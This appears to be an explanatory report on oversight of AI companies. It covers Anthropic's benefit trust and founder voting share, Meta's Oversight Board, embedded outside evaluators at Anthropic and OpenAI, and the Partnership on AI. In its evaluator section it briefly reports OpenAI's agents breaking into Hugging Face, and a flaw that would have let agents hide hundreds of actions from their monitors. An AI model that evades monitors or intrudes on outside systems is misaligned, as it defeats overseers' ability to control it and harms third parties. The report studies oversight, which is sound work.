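Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees hold Class T shares, which carry almost no claim on profits but let them elect directors. They could elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. They also receive advance notice of certain major board decisions.

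Anthropic chose the first five trustees. The trustees have since chosen their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. They can ask Anthropic for information, but the company may withhold it to protect customers or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Only the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders may enforce the trust, whereas California can go to court over the commitments behind OpenAI's foundation.

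The trustees cannot dismiss anyone who works at Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, written two weeks after the OpenAI crisis. The trustees can only elect directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive but also have duties to stockholders. On the weekend of the crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told anxious investors and clients that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the design, told TheWrap that it could happen there.

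The lawyers also let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, a provision that Morley and colleagues call "a kind of failsafe" for investors. The required supermajority grows over time, on the theory that releasing the company from its commitment should become harder as its technology grows more powerful.

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had published neither the size of the supermajority nor the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman then obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that changing the trust's powers in the charter also required the votes of 75% of the board. Once the trustees had elected three of the five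 directors, those directors could block such a change. This protected the trust better than the critics had assumed, but it covered only the charter. The trust agreement, which Stein-Perlman could not see, might contain other ways to weaken the trust.

### A slow start

Under the charter, the trust was to get its full share of the board by May 24, 2027, or eight months after the directors determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The directors thus decided when the eight months began. Time reported in 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the previous year alone, although some of that may have been promised but not yet paid. Anthropic announced a majority of trust-appointed directors only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

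Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, tried to check the count and thought Anthropic had probably included Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If so, the trust's majority depended on an executive whom the board oversees. Another director, Jay Kreps, left in May, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in late September that one of the seven board seats was vacant.

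The trustees had left seats empty before. Two of the original five, both of whom knew AI risk well, left within a year. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, left in April 2024. Stein-Perlman noted some months later that the trust had replaced neither of them and had not filled an empty board seat.

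The newer appointees come from other fields and include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. Kingston counted only three trustees in 2026: Fontaine, Bernanke and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of AI much less well. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it quoted Shah as saying that the trust wanted people with "expertise, independence, and sound judgment". That is a reasonable standard for a body that chooses directors, but trustees who cannot judge a technical warning themselves will depend on the company's staff to explain it.

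### What the public offering changed

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, 2026, published its prospectus on October 26 and began trading on November 19. It raised about $81 billion. A lawyer who compared the seven drafts of the filing for The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that in the first draft the trust had control and the founders had no special share, but that a later draft gave the founders one.

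Anthropic created a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary stockholder matters, however many other shares it issues. Founder LLC holds the share for the seven co-founders: the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, a majority of the members decides how the share votes, so four people can control it. If the founders cannot agree, the share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes. The share has no fixed end date, but Business Standard, citing The Information, reported that it would last as long as three of the seven keep a minimum number of shares.

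Clark thus runs the Anthropic Institute while holding one of the seven votes that control most stockholder decisions.

The trust kept its central power to elect and remove a majority of the board, which now has seven seats. The founders' share decides the elections for the other seats. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque but says it elects four directors and can stop company decisions. In 2023, Anthropic's lawyers had described only a right to advance notice.

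The trustees can also still be overruled, but different people now control that power. Before the offering, critics worried about outside investors. Fortune (2026) described a paper that considered Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end it. Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, now hold shares without ordinary voting rights. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Employees received their own class of shares for these special votes, with voting power almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

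The trust is therefore better protected from investors than it was in 2023, but more exposed to the people who run the company. At OpenAI in 2023, the board lost because the staff sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's arrangement gives an alliance of staff and chief executive a formal vote. Its employees might side with the trustees in a dispute about safety, since many joined because of the company's mission. But they also own stock, which would probably lose value if the trustees forced out a popular chief executive.

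The founders' special share lapses once too few of them remain invested, and the employees' shares lapse with it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that. But he also expects AI to have changed the world before then, based on Anthropic's own estimates of how fast the technology is moving. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that once the founders' share lapses, the board would divide into three groups, each serving three-year terms, so that nobody could replace the whole board at once.

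Because the trust alone elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. It also created a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who worked in the White House in Trump's first term. Neither has a background in AI research.

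### Warnings to investors and criticism from outside

The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are a better guide to who holds power than to what the company intends, because companies list even unlikely risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, the company warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, that their votes do not depend on how much of the company they own, and that the structure may make an unwanted takeover harder. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic also warns that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders.

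*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a skeptical Los Angeles Times column, counts 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's 318-page prospectus. The columnist complains that public shareholders must simply trust seven people to do right by humanity. Anthropic declined to comment, citing rules that restrict what a company may say before a listing. In the prospectus, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

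Public shareholders are the group most likely to object to an expensive delay, so their lack of power is not a problem for safety. But nobody outside the company gained that power instead, which is a problem. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can refuse when profit and safety conflict. On most matters that come to a vote, the founders can. The trustees can refuse only through the directors they elect, and only if the founders and employees do not unite against them.

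On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that they criticized Anthropic for dropping, in February 2026, its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. By the company's account, the trust did not yet have a majority on the board at that time. The trust had a majority by April, but Anthropic had not restored the commitment by November.

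Dario Amodei had answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, in October. His reply, which Mowshowitz summarizes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, listed decisions that had cost the company money, including the delay of its Mythos model, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that circumstances forced several of the decisions. The list is evidence that Anthropic's managers will sometimes give up money for safety, but not that the trust made them do so.

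### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board rules on what people post on Facebook and Instagram. Its charter gives it no say over the AI models that Meta builds. The board is relevant here because Meta has been subject to its rulings for six years, long enough to show how a company behaves once such a board is no longer new.

In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for a board of outside experts. The board began taking cases in October 2020. Facebook chose the first four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other members. The trustees formally appoint members and can remove them for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for a ruling the company dislikes. Both the company and the trustees must agree to any change to the charter.

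The board rules on whether particular posts should stay up, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. It also recommends changes to Meta's policies, sometimes in a long advisory opinion that Meta has requested. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but may reject them.

In January 2023, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta left up as newsworthy. That June, Meta's Oversight Board issued a binding ruling to remove the video and a non-binding recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts, which could have lost it access to the Cambodian government.

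MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta carried out about 75% of them. A recommendation to give users a clearer explanation counts the same in that figure as one that would slow the business, so the figure is weak evidence of how Meta treats advice that would hurt its business.

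### Rulings on AI-made media

In February 2024 the board considered a video of President Joe Biden, edited to make an ordinary moment with his adult granddaughter look improper. The board agreed that Meta could leave it up, because Meta's rule covered only video that was made with AI and showed people saying things they had not said, and this video did neither. But the board called the rule incoherent, because video edited without AI can also mislead viewers, and recommended labels instead of removal in most cases. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-made material.

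Later that year the board took two cases about sexually explicit AI images of real women, one a public figure in India and the other in the United States. Meta had taken down the American image. A user had reported the Indian one, but the report closed automatically after 48 hours without a review, and Meta removed the image only after the board took up the case. The board ruled that both images had to be removed. It also told Meta to base its rule on whether the person had consented rather than whether the image was "derogatory". The ruling covered only the two images, so it was up to Meta to fix the system that had closed the report without a review.

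### The changes of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would replace its fact-checking program in the United States with notes written by users. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigrants and transgender people, and limited the automatic removal of posts to more serious violations. Zuckerberg argued that the fact-checkers had been politically biased and that Meta's systems had removed too much legitimate speech.

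These were the largest changes to Meta's content rules since the board began work, and Meta made them without asking the board for an advisory opinion. The charter did not require it to ask. In a batch of rulings in April, the board objected that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published nothing about whether it had first studied their effect on human rights. In the same rulings, the board ordered Meta to take down three posts about the riots in Britain the previous summer and allowed two contested posts about transgender people to stay up. Meta had to follow the decisions on individual posts but could keep its new policy.

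### Funding in 2026

A company cannot take back money it has put into an irrevocable trust, but it can decline to add more. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years to its Oversight Board, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In May 2026 Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the board, announced a further payment to keep it running through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, he added that Meta would keep referring difficult cases and responding to recommendations. The board gave no figure, but MediaPost put the payment at $13 million, less than half of one year's funding under the 2024 commitment.

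Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites sources who said that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signaled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop paying after that. The staff expected layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. It was trying to save money for AI infrastructure and handing more of its content moderation to automated systems. In one option under discussion, the board's trust would break with Meta and set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

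Meta can reduce the Oversight Board's influence by sending it fewer cases and less money, while keeping every formal promise. It has not needed to amend the board's charter, dismiss a member or defy a binding ruling. Other platforms could give the board more than one source of income, but they would have to volunteer to have their decisions reviewed.

### Votes compared with money

Anthropic's trustees get their main power from shares, so the company cannot weaken their votes by cutting a budget when it is unhappy with them. Getting rid of the trust would take a formal vote by the founders and employees together, whereas Meta's board can lose most of its importance without a vote.

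The Oversight Board has the better record of publicly opposing the company that set it up. It has overturned Meta's decisions many times and published its reasons, and it has criticized the company's most important policy change while Meta was funding it. In its best-known case, in May 2021, it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the suspension could not be indefinite. The ruling required Facebook to choose a new penalty, and the company set the suspension at two years. The board's binding rulings cover only individual posts and accounts, so none has forced Meta to give up a major product or a large source of revenue.

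The trustees have far more formal power, since a board majority can replace a chief executive or delay a model. There is no public case of the trust using that power against management. The trustees may have prevented bad decisions in private, as good directors often do, or they may never have disagreed strongly with the founders. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic does not publish the trustees' advice.

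The listing makes the trust's changes to the board easier to follow, because American rules require a listed company to report within four business days when a director joins or leaves. If the trustees remove a director whom the founders wanted to keep, investors will learn within a week that the director has left, whether or not Anthropic explains why.

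## Outside evaluators with inside access

Outside evaluators can test a model themselves, whereas Anthropic's trustees depend on the company's staff to explain a technical warning. But unlike the trustees, who can replace directors, evaluators have no vote in the company. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that separated from another research group in 2023. It found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. Apollo Research, founded the same year as METR, looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions.

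No developer owns these outside evaluators, so none can rewrite their charters or dismiss their directors. But the evaluators can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

### Testing under the company's contract

Until the autumn of 2026, developers usually had final approval over what evaluators published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts. Evaluators had to submit any publication for written approval, and any results they obtained from an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

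At the top of its June assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that the company's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. In practice, then, the review went beyond checking for trade secrets, because a communications team looks after the company's reputation.

In a pilot that summer, from July 21 to August 11, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher on site to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, OpenAI escorted them and lent them devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the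 evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified this.

### Six METR employees at Anthropic

On September 12, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

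Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design details because it fears leaks, since evaluators may also work with competitors, though it says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. The six cannot share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

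Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This right to comment is an improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI, because readers can at least learn that something is missing and whether METR objected.

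METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without permission. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. Anthropic has good reason to check a biosecurity report for dangerous details, but a right to approve the whole report also lets it withhold the conclusion.

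### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. California had just sued the company over its safety record, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI cited its commitment to independent assessments under the White House accord of September.

OpenAI agreed on a separate scope with each of the four groups. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

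- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, such as that training did not reward models for working against their developers, and publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.
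- Transluce, a research group, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work and points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

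Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI approves, although it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo, it must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. These rules protect the company from rumor, but they also prevent employees from raising complaints with Apollo in confidence.

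Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired two other safety researchers, and Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were fair, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell assessors.

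OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also let these groups in voluntarily. But the terms Apollo accepted show how little bargaining power evaluators have. At the end of September, Apollo Research argued on its blog that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later it accepted much less and called it an ambitious first step.

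### Who holds the levers

The six levers work differently here because the company is the evaluators' host and not their owner.

| Question | Lever | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluators? | Appointments | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who chooses the question? | Mandate | METR | OpenAI and each group together |
| Who pays? | Money | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and access | OpenAI's policy is to offer payment; METR takes none |
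| Who can redact? | Publication | Anthropic, in fixed categories | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who can delay a report? | Publication | Anthropic has announced no such right | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Whom can evaluators question? | Staff | Anthropic's employees generally | For Apollo, employees OpenAI has approved |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Access to models | Anthropic, since no law obliges it to continue | OpenAI, for the same reason; Apollo's and Transluce's terms are short anyway |

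Anthropic has given up much more control over the mandate and publication than OpenAI has. OpenAI agreed not to redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable, but it may still redact the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers could then be left with a criticism that they cannot check and the company can easily dispute.

Most importantly, both companies still control access. A company that dislikes a report doesn't need to censor it, because it can offer a narrower scope next time or choose a different evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies, even as states begin to pass laws on licensing evaluators and auditing developers.

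Companies have reason to worry that visiting evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and evaluators are also attractive targets for hackers. METR discloses two security incidents from 2026 on its *Updates* page. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. These risks justify background checks and locked laptops, but not letting the company choose which question the evaluators investigate.

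### Where the bank examiner comparison fails

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision. Regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to notice trouble before it reaches the public, because a big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. An AI company likewise knows its models better than outsiders do.

But bank examiners do not need a bank's invitation. American law requires regulators to examine most banks on site at least once every 12 to 18 months. Examiners may go through a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. If they find something wrong, their agency can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. METR has none of these powers, and Anthropic itself has admitted that the parallel is imperfect.

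Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

Unlike METR, bank examiners do not publish their reports. They have less need to, because the agency that receives the full report can act on it. METR can only persuade its readers, and nobody with authority over Anthropic is guaranteed to see the full version of a redacted report. Redaction therefore weakens METR's work much more than secrecy weakens a bank examination.

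Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, offers a model in between. It can order an independent expert review of a firm, which the firm must pay for and cannot decline. Kalkar and colleagues borrow the idea for settling disputes over AI evaluations.

### Who pays the evaluators

Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, and borrowers usually pay the agencies that rate their debt. An auditor who wants to be hired again may avoid reporting bad news. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen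 group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Checking the smoke from a chimney is much simpler than judging whether a model might deceive its developers, and evaluators' reports on AI companies are harder to recheck.

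METR has the strictest funding rules of the groups described here. It relies on donations and refuses payment for its assessments. According to its donation page, it cannot accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described an earlier, looser rule in an online post. METR was then open to gifts from individual employees, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. Barnes also wrote that high pay at AI companies made it hard to recruit. METR can now afford the stricter rule because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still accepts free access and computing credits, known as tokens, from the companies it assesses, and uses them for both research and evaluations.

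*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025), by contrast, argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work. Apollo Research (2026) then announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation with outside investors. It now also develops tools for monitoring AI agents, first for companies at the forefront of building or using them, so a company it assesses could also become a customer. Apollo has reserved some board seats for directors who are independent of its funders and may put its mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. These seats protect Apollo from its investors' influence more than from a large customer's.

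OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on an assessment's results, but a company can still decide which evaluator to hire next. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found evaluators and company staff often share professional networks, friends and ideas about which risks matter. METR's funding from donors does not remove these ties.

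### The report on Anthropic's pace

The best example of an evaluator contradicting its host came on November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR, which Anthropic had invited to review its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

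This is good evidence that METR can tell the public that Anthropic's own account was misleading, but weaker evidence that it can publish something Anthropic badly wants to hide. Anthropic's chief executive was already warning that the technology was moving too fast, and investors may like news of a company's rapid progress. Anthropic does not appear to have objected to the conclusion, and Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said that many of METR's findings matched his own.

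Anthropic did object to the details. METR said redactions limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration. McCandlish conceded that this made it harder for others to check METR's work, but said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to speed up. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is also a safety argument.

McCandlish said this review was separate from the program for evaluators inside the company, so it did not test the October terms. There is still no public case of an evaluator publishing a finding after a developer asked it not to.

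## The Partnership on AI and earlier bodies shared by companies and civil society

Anthropic can end METR's access, and OpenAI can choose not to invite Apollo back, because each company alone decides which evaluators to let in. Shared control is meant to prevent such unilateral decisions, since no single party can then close an institute or rewrite its purpose. In multistakeholder governance, companies, researchers, civil society groups (campaigners, charities and other nonprofits) and sometimes governments run a body together.

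In most such bodies, companies and nonprofits share a board, with academics usually on the nonprofit side. Members look for wording they can all accept, then issue guidance that companies may follow or ignore. The Partnership on AI is the longest-running large example in AI.

### How the Partnership works

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Apple took a board seat in January 2017, when the first six directors from outside the big companies also joined. The Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* says the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofit organizations. Google and DeepMind share one seat.

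Equal numbers are only a rough guide to whose interests the directors share. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) lists Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, as one of those six. OpenAI was still a nonprofit lab at the time, and Amodei is now Anthropic's chief executive.

The directors approve the Partnership's overall research plan but do not decide what individual projects conclude. Each company pays an annual contribution, which it cannot reserve for a particular project, but a company that dislikes the Partnership's general direction can leave and stop paying. In 2025 companies provided 53% of revenue and philanthropic funders 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The board also approves every new partner, so company directors have a say in which critics may join.

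### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019 and resigned in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Members also disagreed so widely that the resulting documents were of little use to Access Now, which wanted an outright ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance.

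VentureBeat (2020) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members of the Partnership, had led or supported bans on facial recognition, while two other members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among its best-known sellers. The Partnership had published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

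Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the organization had been running programs for only two years. She said it decided case by case where it could have the most effect. As evidence of progress, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos). She also pointed to work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies involved.

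Access Now's complaint about the ban is the weaker one. When it joined, it had already written that ethical principles were only a first step and needed to be backed by binding safeguards, and a board that included Amazon and Microsoft was never likely to agree to a ban.

The complaint about influence is harder to answer, because the Partnership was meant to influence companies. Lyons had told VentureBeat in another interview that it was trying to push them to behave in ways "they're not naturally inclined toward". Facebook and Microsoft had their own reasons to want better deepfake detectors, so their participation in the contest is poor evidence that the Partnership changed their behavior. Amazon and Microsoft did suspend sales of facial recognition to police, but that was in June 2020, during mass protests, and Lyons did not claim credit.

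Amnesty, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members of the Partnership on AI in 2020, but none of them appears on the list of partners in its 2025 annual report. This does not prove that they left in protest, since groups also leave such bodies for other reasons, such as lack of time. Several other critics of the industry have stayed, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute.

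### What the Partnership had produced by 2026

The Partnership now has more than 150 partners. Its best-known product is a set of voluntary practices for synthetic media (images, video and sound made with AI). Eighteen organizations wrote up how they had applied the practices. *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of this work, lists participants as different as the BBC, OpenAI, TikTok and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. It also says that some people are frustrated by the Partnership's closeness to industry, although most partners come from civil society and many of them want to work with companies. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the Partnership's early agreements on generative AI as non-binding.

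The Partnership also publicly assesses AI developers. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how well 13 developers document the effects of their models once people are using them, and called progress "uneven". The report criticizes voluntary commitments and recent laws for increasingly sending information to officials privately. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see whether developers share usage data, support research on social effects and report incidents. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are paying partners, so the Partnership was probably judging several of its own funders, but it was working from documents that the developers had chosen to publish.

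In July 2026 Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organizations will record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy, and an annual report based on those records. The hub will open to the public in spring 2027. Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, said in the announcement that the field had plenty of principles but lacked proof that anyone was following them. Since organizations will describe their own actions, the hub will supply that proof only if somebody checks the entries. In September Finlay also called for stronger independent evaluation of AI systems, according to GZERO Media's *How AI safety must evolve as agentic AI advances* (2026).

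Shared ownership has helped the Partnership survive. Google dissolved its own advisory council after nine days in 2019, but it has been a member of the Partnership for ten years. Jatin Aythora of the BBC has succeeded Apple's Jerremy Holland as chair. Public examples of a company giving up a product or a sale because of the Partnership's advice are hard to find. Anthropic is not on the 2025 list of partners.

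### Forty initiatives outside AI

Other industries have tried shared governance for longer. In the 1990s, campaigners against sweatshops and deforestation began drafting codes of conduct with the companies they had been attacking. Consumers see some of the results in the labels on coffee and wood.

In 2010 Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic began a one-semester project on whether such initiatives helped the people they were meant to protect. The project grew into a nonprofit, MSI Integrity, which published its conclusions in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). The report covered 40 international initiatives that had a board drawn from several kinds of party, set standards affecting human rights, and had some way of checking whether members complied. They included the Forest Stewardship Council and Fairtrade International. The only one from the technology industry was the Global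 Network Initiative, which deals with governments' demands for censorship and users' data.

For MSI Integrity's *Rethinking MSIs*, researchers read more than 1,500 pages of rules, observed meetings and interviewed hundreds of people. These included almost 120 workers and residents from the Philippines, Nigeria and Cameroon who worked or lived near participating companies. *Rethinking MSIs* reports that most of this group knew little or nothing about the initiatives and rarely knew that they could complain.

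| What MSI Integrity checked | Which initiatives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and civil society both on the main board | Those that publish its membership | 98% |
| People affected by the industry on the main board | Those that publish its membership | 13% |
| A procedure for complaints | All 40 | 27 |
| Publication of how specific complaints ended | The 27 with a procedure | 7 |
| A public list of suspended or expelled members | The 18 able to discipline members | 11 |
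| Direct measurement, within five years, of effects on the people to be protected | The 20 oldest | 5 |

MSI Integrity concluded that the experiment had failed. The initiatives were good places to learn, build trust and try things out, but governments should not rely on them to protect anyone's rights. They worked when companies sincerely wanted to change but could do little once that goodwill broke down, and a company that disliked a finding against it could withdraw.

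### Objections to the study

Bennett Freeman, who had helped to found or run four of the initiatives, replied on the blog of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that the 40 differ too much for a single verdict and that nobody had meant them to replace governments. Freeman said they were a first step where governments could not or would not act, and that some have detailed procedures for making companies show what they have done. Freeman conceded that all four had serious flaws. The Fair Labor Association, for example, had no trade unions on its board.

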